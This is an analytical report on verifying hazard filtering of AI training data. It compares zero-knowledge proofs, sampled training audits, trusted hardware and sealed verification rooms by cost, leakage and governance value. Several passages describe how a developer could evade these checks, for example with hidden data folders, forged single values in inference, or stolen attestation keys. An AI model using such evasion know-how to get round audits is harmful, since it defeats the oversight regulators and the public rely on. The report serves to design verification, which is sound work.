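Trust may be a bigger obstacle to wrapping than the computation it takes. Wrapping often requires a trusted setup, a one-time ceremony that produces the system's public parameters. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from the ceremony could forge proofs, so a rival state would probably insist on taking part. According to RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model*, its wrapped proofs rely on such a ceremony and on elliptic curves that a quantum computer could break, while its unwrapped proofs rely on neither.

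### Provers that do not hide data by default

Most zkVMs are not zero-knowledge unless the developer wraps their proofs, according to a16z crypto. Jolt was not zero-knowledge until its developers added the folding step.

RISC Zero was designed to hide its inputs, but Haböck and Al Kindi found gaps in how it and two other systems, Plonky2 and Triton, hid theirs. In a July 2024 advisory, RISC Zero (2024) acknowledged that versions up to 1.0.2 were not provably zero-knowledge, though it knew of no attack. The projects have since patched the gaps. On its undated security page, RISC Zero still says that it has not written a mathematical proof of zero knowledge and urges caution where privacy is critical.

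According to the same page, proofs reveal how long the program ran unless the developer passes them through recursion. A filter would take longer on a block with many flagged documents, so separate proofs for each block could show which parts of the corpus contain the most sensitive text.

*zkVM exploration* describes SP1's default output as a list of plain STARK proofs, with two optional wrapped formats. That description does not establish that the default output hides anything.

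Among the inference provers, neither Sable nor FlashProve can yet hide a corpus. DeepProve is labeled "zk", but that is weak evidence about its default settings. *Chosen-Instance Attack* (Mohnblatt, 2024) discusses how short proofs leak information when they lack zero knowledge.

### What leaks from a perfect proof

A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret inputs but not the statement being proved. In the filter design above, the final proof includes the number of documents read and the number kept, so everyone learns the size of the corpus and how much the filter removed.

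These totals can reveal more when the developer updates its corpus. If it adds one document and the number removed rises by one in the new proof, the filter must have removed that document. The developer could keep the exact counts secret and prove only that they lie in a wide range. The range still needs a lower limit, because otherwise the developer could run the filter on a tiny corpus.

A public classifier also leaks information about the retained corpus. Anyone can run it on a web page, and if the page scores above the threshold, that exact text cannot be in the corpus. Keeping the classifier secret prevents this but makes the proof harder to interpret.

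The secret data also has to be on the machines that generate the proof. A developer that rents 10,000 GPUs for the job must trust their owner with the data, even if the finished proof hides it.

### Rerunning the training

Rerunning training is harder than rerunning a filter, because different types of GPU round differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solves this by having the trainer log its rounding. Both the trainer and the auditor compute each layer in higher precision than they need, then round the result.

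Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to one decimal place. The trainer's GPU gets 0.3499, which rounds to 0.3, and the auditor's gets 0.3501, which rounds to 0.4. The log records that the trainer rounded down, so the auditor also rounds down and both continue from 0.3.

With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights when fine-tuning GPT-2 and when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The method took 6 seconds for a training step of VGG-11, the network used to test Kaizen, compared with the 22 minutes reported in Kaizen's first preprint.

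Both sides hash their saved weights into a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare hashes down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes 20 comparisons. A judge then has to rerun only the training interval just before the disputed checkpoint.

The method replaces cryptographic soundness with the assumption that at least one auditor is honest. Every auditor also sees the data and the weights. A dishonest trainer could falsify some entries in the rounding log, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would give the trainer little control over the model, because the auditor rarely needs the log. At most 9 in 100 million entries changed the auditor's result.

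At frontier scale, the size of the log would be a problem. Training GPT-2 produced about 20 MB of log per 512-token step. At that rate, 50 trillion tokens would produce almost 2 exabytes, and a larger model would need more. The auditor also has to repeat the whole run. For a $500 million run, that would cost $650 million to $850 million at the measured overhead, still far less than the $20 billion or more for a full proof.

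### Checking random intervals

An auditor can save most of that money by rerunning only part of the training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to them. A committee then reruns randomly chosen intervals and compares gradients at the end of each one.

OVIG allows results to differ within a limit. Before training, someone runs the same steps on several types of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. The committee rejects an interval if its differences exceed three times that range. This avoids the rounding log, and Su and colleagues estimate that it needs about 1,100 times less storage than Srivastava and colleagues' method.

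In the main cost estimate, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals, and a committee of five checks 25 of them. This adds 14.3% to the computation. The system caught every attempted attack in the intervals it checked, including subtle ones. In a single-step test on a language model with 4 billion parameters, changing one input token produced gradient differences about 700 times the limit. The check would probably also catch a batch from a hidden folder.

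However, the committee checks only 5% of the intervals, so it has a 5% chance of catching a company that cheats in one interval and about a 40% chance if it cheats in ten. OVIG relies on a deposit to make cheating unprofitable. By its formula, the deposit would have to exceed about $2.1 billion if cheating in one interval were worth $100 million to a developer that received no payment for the training. A deposit may deter a company, but a government with military reasons to cheat might accept the loss.

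OVIG also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that someone measured the normal differences between GPUs correctly. When Su and colleagues applied limits from one dataset to another, they wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, an honest company would fail at least one of 25 checks about 24% of the time. The committee sees the training data. The tests cover fine-tuning and small models, not frontier pretraining.

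### Sampling the steps of one inference

Proofs of inference also take much less computation if the verifier accepts less certainty. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the company runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input. For each neuron on the path, the company reveals the inputs and weights, and the verifier recomputes the neuron's value.

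For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof on the same machine. The revealed values take up 3.14 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM's proof.

This method assumes that a cheating company runs a different model, whose intermediate values differ in many places. The tests support that assumption even for closely related models, such as the base and chat versions of Llama 2. But a company that forges the values directly can change just one value. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, a random path has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching that change.

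Anchuri and colleagues suggest that their guarantee covers any kind of cheating when a classifier has only two possible outputs, but the same weakness seems to apply there. A dishonest developer could change one value in the last hidden layer so that a dangerous document scored below the threshold. If the verifier checked one path for every document, it would very probably catch a developer who did this to 5,000 documents, but it would have only about a 1% chance of catching one who did it to ten.

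The method is better suited to a chatbot too large for its users to run than to a classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large. When well optimised, such a classifier needs only about four milliseconds of GPU time per flagged document, so a verifier that is allowed to see the data can rerun it.

Secrecy can also reduce the computation needed for checking if the verifier holds the secret. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a user who sends an encrypted prompt to a company running a public model. The user hides three extra tokens in the prompt and already knows the correct outputs for them. The company cannot tell which tokens these are, so it risks being caught if it runs a cheaper model. One version of this method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for Llama 2 with 7 billion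 parameters. The method would not work for a developer filtering its own corpus, because the developer can read the documents and could recognise the ones a verifier had planted.

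## Proving the filter alone compared with proving the whole run

A hazard filter takes about 30,000 times less arithmetic than the training run that follows it, and this gap largely determines which of the two a developer can feasibly prove. The estimate is for Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the sampling design, with its training data rounded to 15 trillion tokens. It assumes that a keyword search flags a tenth of the corpus and that a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters reads only that tenth.

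For each token, a network uses nearly every weight in one multiplication and one addition. Running a network with N parameters over D tokens therefore takes about 2ND operations. Training adds a backward pass with about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to 6ND:

- Filter: 2 × (0.4 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations
- Training: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

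The size of the corpus cancels out of the ratio, which depends only on the two models and on the share of the corpus that the classifier reads:

training / filter = 3 × N(model) / (share read × N(classifier))

A larger classifier, or one that reads more of the corpus, narrows the gap quickly. The last column of this table assumes that proving any computation takes 1,000 times as much work as running it:

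| Filter | Training divided by filter | Work to prove the filter, relative to the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion parameters, reads a tenth | 30,000 | 3% |
| 0.4 billion parameters, reads everything | 3,000 | 33% |
| 13 billion parameters, reads everything | 93 | 11 times the run |

At the same overhead, proving the training would take 1,000 times the compute of the run itself. Proving a filter is therefore tractable only if the filter is small. Proving a filter that uses a large prompted model to read every document would also be intractable.

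Current provers do worse than this on small classifiers. At the earlier estimates of $420,000 to $2.4 million per trillion tokens, proving the classifier's scores for this corpus would cost $6 million to $36 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a $100 million budget for the training run.

The overhead is probably higher for training than for inference, but nobody has measured the difference well. Xia and colleagues report overheads of 249 to 341 times for zkLLM and 5,000 to 11,100 times for a VeriLoRA fine-tuning step, both on models with 7 billion parameters. At 2,048 tokens, these figures imply that inference without a proof took 0.19 seconds and a fine-tuning step without a proof took 0.023 seconds. A fine-tuning step includes a forward pass, so it can't be eight times faster than inference on the same type of GPU. The two baselines must cover different amounts of the model,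 so the operation count is a more reliable guide than these overheads.

### Why documents are easier to prove than gradient steps

The filter's jobs need to share very little data. In the trillion-token design, each job passes on a range of positions, two hashes and two counts, roughly a hundred bytes in total. A training step passes on every weight and the optimiser's two averages for each, which come to 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

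The classifier's weights also never change, so the developer can use the same commitment for millions of documents and has no gradients or optimiser updates to prove.

Integer arithmetic is also less risky for a filter than for training. If rounding makes the classifier slightly worse, the developer can measure the effect before training starts, whereas pretraining a frontier model in integers would risk making the model itself worse.

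The developer can prove the filter before, during or after training, as long as it publishes the roots in time and keeps the documents and the secret random numbers. But sampled training checks need repeatable arithmetic and hashing from the first step, and a developer that left these out can add them only by repeating the run.

### What a filter-only proof leaves open

Let S be the set of documents the model actually learned from. The claim that matters for safety is

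S ⊆ R = { d ∈ D : f(d) < t }

A filter-only proof establishes the equation on the right. S does not appear anywhere in the proof, so the proof would be equally valid if the developer had trained on R, on the unfiltered corpus or on nothing at all. That leaves three gaps:

- The retained corpus may not be the training corpus.
- Other data may have entered from a hidden folder, through the starting weights or in fine-tuning after pretraining.
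- Someone may have removed or reworded dangerous documents in the raw corpus before the commitment.

A proof of training would tie the model to the retained corpus and rule out training on most other data, but it would not verify the committed dataset itself. Tan and colleagues leave the problem of forged datasets to trusted sources, external authentication or "additional proofs".

Balan and colleagues treat the authenticity of the raw data as a separate stage of the pipeline, which involves checking digital signatures on the original items. This works for photographs from cameras that sign their pictures, but most web text has no comparable signature. A developer that starts from a public web crawl could instead commit to the crawl's published files, whose hashes anyone can recompute, and prove every later step from there. This would not help with licensed or private text.

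### Whether it is still worth having

A filter-only proof prevents a developer from claiming that it ran a filter when it didn't, passing off a weaker filter as the stated one, or misstating how much text it removed. A developer that has run the filter and produced the proof already has a clean corpus, so it usually has little reason to train on other data. It has more reason to do so if the filter uses only keywords, because such a filter discards more of the harmless text. The proof would not deter a developer that wants its model to have the dangerous knowledge from training on unfiltered data.

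The proof is more useful if evidence about S emerges later. Suppose a developer publishes the root of R, proves the filter and signs a statement that it trained only on R. A year later, an employee gives investigators the files for one training batch, which include a document describing how to grow a dangerous virus. The investigators ask the developer for the document's Merkle path. If the developer cannot produce one, the document was not in R and the signed statement was false. If it can, the filter proof shows that the document scored below t, so the classifier made an error and the developer may have been honest.

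A single leaked batch is informative only with both the dated root and the filter proof. Without the dated root, the developer could assemble a "retained corpus" after the leak that included every document in the batch, and without the filter proof, it could have put dangerous documents in R from the start.

The investigators still need the developer's cooperation, because the secret random numbers prevent them from finding a document in the tree themselves. The rules should therefore count a refusal as a failure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do this for sampled training steps. If the developer can't open a commitment, the auditor rejects the run instead of drawing another sample. Investigators also need to show that the leaked files are genuine, which the filter proof cannot do.

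Much of this value comes from the commitments, which take almost no computation. A developer could publish the roots of D and R and the hash of the filter now, and produce the proof only if someone asks for it. In the sampling design, the promises that a developer can commit to before training include a field for the hash of its data filter, which it can reveal immediately or on demand.

### Arguments about separating the two proofs

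Nobody seems to have published an argument specifically for or against proving a hazard filter without the training run. The closest argument in favour comes from Balan and colleagues, who oppose a single proof of the whole pipeline. They object to the engineering work it would require and to repeating the proof of training every time the model answered a question. They also note that a proof system optimised for training may be inefficient for inference, and vice versa. This applies to a filter because scoring documents is inference. They add that some uses need assurance about only one or two stages.

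They argue for separate proofs that share commitments, though, and complain that few existing systems connect one stage to the next. Connecting stages can be difficult because two proof systems often convert the same model to integers in different ways. A filter and a training run largely avoid this problem because they use different models and share only text, which has no fractions to round. However, both provers must handle the same hash function efficiently, or the developer must prove that two trees contain the same documents.

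Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose pretraining, rather than data filtering, as their first target, partly because every later version of a model derives from it and can't be verified unless the pretraining can be. Their design treats a claim about data content as an addition to the training record. The dependence on pretraining is a good reason not to treat a filter proof as sufficient, but a weaker reason to build the training check first. A filter proof remains useful once a training check exists, because the root of R can then serve as the committed dataset.

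### Four packages compared

**Filter proof alone.** The remaining work is mainly engineering, to connect the existing parts into one prover for a real classifier and corpus.

**Filter proof and sampled training checks.** With 500 to 1,000 full-step audits, the 2026 sampling design would add $9 million to $24 million to the cost of a $100 million training run, but nobody has built it yet.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a faster method that already runs on models with up to 2 billion parameters. It records a hash of each batch and a fingerprint of the weights after every step, and replays some steps at random. The fingerprint multiplies the weights by fixed numbers and adds up the results. With two weights, 3 and 1, and the numbers 0.6 and 0.8, it is

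0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

A developer that secretly changed only one weight would change the fingerprint. To keep it at 2.6, the developer would have to change both weights, for example by adding 4 to the first and subtracting 3 from the second. A real fingerprint consists of many such sums, so a hidden change has to alter many weights at once, which a replay is likely to expose. In the largest test, the method made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

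The fast version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. This assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, their first application, but a frontier developer or a government has far more resources to reverse-engineer the program. The verifier also needs the starting and final weights, which a developer of a closed model would show at most to a regulator.

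**Filter proof and trusted hardware.** Some chips can run a program in isolation and sign a statement of what they ran. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later reruns randomly chosen parts on such chips. The system slows training by 11 to 36%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stores 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 training samples. If each sample were an average web document, a 15-trillion-token run would need one to two exabytes of storage.

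Estimates of when suitable hardware will be ready differ widely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that serious effort could make it possible to verify AI data centres within a few years, using narrow-purpose devices and a jointly verified data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years, because their estimate includes design, formal checking, manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters. They also doubt that rival states would trust chips from a handful of companies.

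A verifier that trusts the hardware to check the training could also trust it to run the filter, which would take a tiny fraction of the computation a proof needs. The cryptographic filter proof is therefore useful mainly as a safeguard in case someone later extracts the chips' secret keys. Every signed statement about the training would then become doubtful, but the filter proof would still hold.

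Proving a full $100 million training run would cost $4 billion to $10 billion at the overheads of the best inference provers. Verification can also be slow. Xia and colleagues found that VeriLoRA's verifier took 14 to 31% as long as its prover, so a long run would need recursion to shorten verification.

| Package | Cost on a $100 million run | Assurance that training used only R | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
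| Filter proof alone | $6 million to $37 million, or under $1 million for keywords only | none | parts exist, no complete prover |
| With sampled checks | a further $9 million to $24 million | catches large hidden datasets | about three years, by its designers' estimate |
| With trusted hardware | a further $11 million to $36 million | depends on the chips and on how many steps they check | a few years to ten |
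| With a full proof | a further $4 billion or more | cryptographic, for every proved step | small networks only |

The second package offers the best balance for a verifier who is mainly worried about large-scale cheating. With 1,000 random checks of training inputs, an auditor has a 99% chance of catching a hidden folder containing 0.5% of the training text, or about 70 billion tokens.

A much smaller folder can be enough to defeat the filter. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, 100,000 tokens undid document filtering. That is less than a thousandth of one training batch in a run of 100,000 steps. The developer could also train on the folder after pretraining, which even a full proof of the pretraining run would not cover. The verifier should therefore test the released weights as well, with a commit-then-test protocol like that of *zkLLMPoT*.

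## Whether AI governance research should give these proofs priority

Researchers who study how to verify compliance with AI rules have mostly ranked zero-knowledge proofs below other methods, chiefly because proving a frontier training run takes so much computation. That is still a good reason to give proofs of training low priority, but a much weaker reason to give proofs of hazard filtering low priority. An influential estimate of the overhead was also too high by a factor of at least a hundred.

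### The estimates behind the low ranking

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system for checking whether large training runs follow rules. He dismissed cryptographic proofs in two sentences, calling them "nonviable" because they carried large efficiency penalties and could not yet scale to the most advanced models. He did not estimate the size of these penalties, and the proof system he cited was a 2020 design for image-recognition networks.

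In Shavit's own proposal, the chips' firmware saves a copy of the model's weights at random moments, the developer keeps a full record of the run, and inspectors later rerun parts of it on machines that both sides trust. He estimated that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021, could catch any training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world.

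Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, compared methods that might work between rival states. They chose six:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that record what the chips send each other
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
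- national intelligence.

They did not strictly rank the six. Chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, some taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, and the methods that depend on people could be ready soonest. Zero-knowledge proofs appear only in an appendix on related work, which says they have "enormous compute overhead costs" and reveal the model's architecture.

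In a footnote, Baker and colleagues roughly estimated in early 2025 that proving inference takes about 500,000 times as much computation as running it. zkLLM had taken 803 seconds to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model. They treated this as one token per 803 seconds and compared it with an ordinary speed of 668 tokens per second on the same type of GPU. But the proof covered 2,048 tokens, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* correctly reports. Dividing by 2,048 reduces the estimate to about 260 times.

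The true overhead may be higher, because a GPU can process a prompt much faster than 668 tokens per second. At its theoretical top speed, an A100 would process the 2,048 tokens in about 0.17 seconds, which would make the overhead about 4,700-fold.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues later cited RAND's 500,000 figure as a training overhead and described their own design as five orders of magnitude better. The comparison is misleading because RAND's figure is for a complete proof of inference, while theirs covers only the extra work during a training run that an auditor will check by sampling.

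Correcting the error makes little difference for training, since a complete proof would be unaffordable at any of these overheads. It matters more for a filter. A well-optimised classifier uses about $140 of compute per trillion tokens, so a proof with an overhead of 500,000 times would cost $70 million. The estimates based on actual GPU provers were between $420,000 and $2.4 million.

Loss of secrecy is also mainly a problem for proofs of training. Balan and colleagues note that these proofs usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The sampling design avoids this by making the procedure a private input. A filter proof reveals nothing about the frontier model, and the classifier may simply be adapted from a public model such as ModernBERT.

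### Rerunning the work in a sealed room

The low-trust design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes that the developer and the verifier are hostile states with excellent hackers. Network taps record hashes of the data that enters and leaves the developer's machines, and the verifier later picks random samples to check. In the preferred version, "plan A", this happens in an isolated room inside the developer's data centre:

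1. The room contains at least three small clusters from different supply chains. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
2. Each cluster receives the same data, checks it against the recorded hashes and reruns the computation.
3. The clusters compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
4. Optical splitters copy the outgoing signal, so both sides see exactly what was released.

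Zero-knowledge proofs are plan B, to be adopted "if and when they mature". They would keep the developer's data off any machine the verifier controls. Plan A would use such machines, so even a few leaked bits could matter, and guards would have to protect every room that holds one. The main obstacles to plan B are the proofs' overhead and the difficulty of reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof, but *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that proofs may already be good enough for checking random samples. If 300 random checks find no fault, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the records are false.

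For a hazard filter, plan A would be hard to improve on once the room existed. Rerunning an optimised classifier on the flagged documents in a trillion tokens takes about 70 GPU-hours, so eight GPUs could do it in nine hours and the verifier would not need to sample. But such rooms do not exist yet, and the public would never be allowed to put a machine in one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply to the sceptics that the impracticality of proofs is "paradigm-bound". They attribute it to existing proofs covering an integer version of the model instead of the arithmetic the GPU actually performs, and to each proof covering a single pass or training step instead of a whole run. Their design proves random samples of the GPU's actual arithmetic.

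This reply sets an easier goal more than it refutes Shavit. Sampling can miss a few bad training steps, and a proof of the whole run would still cost at least 40 times as much as the run itself. Neither problem is serious for a data filter, because the developer can run the classifier in integer arithmetic and prove each document separately.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or change it. When the program finishes, the chip uses a built-in secret key from the manufacturer to sign an attestation, a statement containing hashes of the program, its input and its output. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. For a hazard filter, the attestation could include the roots of the raw and retained corpora and the hash of the filter. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*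 (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an overhead of about 15% on an H100, but that figure comes from earlier work, and the paper's own benchmarks were simulations. At that rate, attestation would add at most $1,500 to the cost of filtering a trillion tokens.

Researchers have broken earlier trusted execution environments with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, and a developer has that access to its own chips. He still thinks attestation may be enough to deter most developers, and that inspectors could find most physical tampering afterwards.

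Rival states have a harder problem, because an opponent may control the manufacturer. The MIRI design cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that was almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. It also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

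The objection that trusted hardware is available now applies to some verifiers but not others. A regulator that trusts the chip's manufacturer has little reason to wait for a proof that costs hundreds of times as much as attestation. In verification between rival states, however, Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both chip features and external devices until substantial further research is done.

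The clearest advantage of proofs is that the verifier needs to trust little hardware. A filter proof requires no special chip, and the verifier can check it on any computer it chooses. The verifier still has to trust the proof software, but that software can be public, and independent experts can search it for bugs. The sampling design for training gives up part of this advantage because it needs a trustworthy tap on the developer's network.

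Anyone can also check a filter proof, including countries that would never get access to the developer's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger states to detect violations, but a public proof would make this unnecessary.

A developer could also combine the two methods by running every computation in a trusted environment and requiring a zero-knowledge proof for a random sample. Chan and colleagues propose this for chatbots on blockchains, with a sample of less than 1%, but it also suits a filter. The trillion-token design has about 800,000 blocks of documents, and proving the classifier's scores for 1% of them would cost about $24,000 at the slower GPU rate. If someone had stolen a chip's key and falsified the results for 800 blocks, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, but the chance would fall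 to about 10% if they had falsified only ten.

### Rules that a proof can and cannot verify

A proof shows only that the developer followed a process. Baker and colleagues point out that, for technical rules in general, even if a verifier can establish that a developer obeyed a rule, someone still has to show that the rule makes people safer. This limitation applies equally to attested chips and sealed rooms, so it doesn't favor them over proofs. It is a reason to fund better classifiers and better tests of filtered models before spending much on any verification method.

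Undeclared activity is a more specific weakness. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, checking the activities that a developer declares and making sure that there are no others. A filter proof helps only with the first. How much this matters depends on the rule:

- "Run this filter over the corpus you have declared" requires the developer to do something. The verifier only has to check that the developer did it, and a filter proof is enough.
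- "Do not train any large model on dangerous text" forbids something. The verifier also has to look for hidden data, hidden training runs and hidden data centres.

For the second rule, Shavit would have governments keep a register of advanced chips. Whistleblowers and interviews could help with every part of it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, and any of them might report a violation. But far fewer people would need to know about a hidden folder of training data, and staff numbers may fall as AI takes over more of the work.

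These methods complement a filter proof, since investigators can ask the developer to locate a leaked document in its committed corpus.

### Who would ask for a proof

Existing rules create more demand for checks on computing power than for checks on data. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Neither threshold covers data filtering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both relied on developers to report their own figures, and they present compute thresholds as the first use of their design. Balan and colleagues mention the AI Act as a setting where proofs of training could be useful, but the Act does not require such proofs.

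Outside auditors do not necessarily need zero-knowledge proofs, because those with access to the corpus can rerun the filter. The demand comes from those to whom the developer will not give access, such as rival governments and the public.

No developer appears to offer a proof that it filtered its training data. The closest commercial effort, by the start-up Attestable, aims to prove how a model produced its answers rather than what data it was trained on.

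Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that research on verification should start before there is demand for it. States rarely agree to limits that they cannot check, and a verification method that takes three years to build will come too late if work on it starts only when negotiations begin. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification system and which Baker and colleagues describe as notoriously violated. This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't favour proofs over other verification methods. States also may not use a method once they have it. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a surprise inspection of another member, although the treaty allows it.

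### Who is paying for the research

Much of the money comes from companies with no particular interest in AI governance. Offchain Labs, a blockchain company, employs several of the researchers who developed Anchuri and colleagues' method for checking inference. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Modulus Labs, introduces proofs of machine learning as an extension of methods already widely used in cryptocurrencies. Investors are also funding proofs for AI services directly. Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026, according to noze.

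Progress has been fast. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that the time needed to prove one token of GPT-2 fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 seconds in three years.

This weakens the case for spending governance money on faster general-purpose provers, since companies will probably build them anyway. But those companies mainly want to prove that a chatbot's answers or a blockchain's transactions were computed correctly. They have little reason to hide a trillion tokens of text, prove that a program read every document, or connect the result to a training run. Governance funders could make more difference by supporting that work, for instance by paying engineers to test a filter proof on a billion tokens.

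Proofs of training are a riskier investment. Wang's grant-funded work on the sampling design could make filter proofs much more useful by linking them to the finished model, but the cryptography might not work.

Developers could already publish hashes of the records of their large training runs, which would take far less computation than these proofs. In 2023, Shavit urged responsible companies to do this. He acknowledged that it would not rule out other, secret runs, but thought it would show that such disclosure was practical. The practice does not seem to have become common. The obstacle may be legal, because a court could later order a company that has committed to its training data to open the commitment, for instance in a copyright case.

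A developer that refuses to publish a hash is unlikely to publish a proof, however fast provers become. Regulators could therefore require commitments to the raw corpus, the filter and the retained corpus before they decide how to check them. The same commitments would work with a sealed room, an attested chip or a zero-knowledge proof. The MIRI design gives a similar rule as an example of what states might agree on, in which developers deposit commitments to their models and training data with an independent body.
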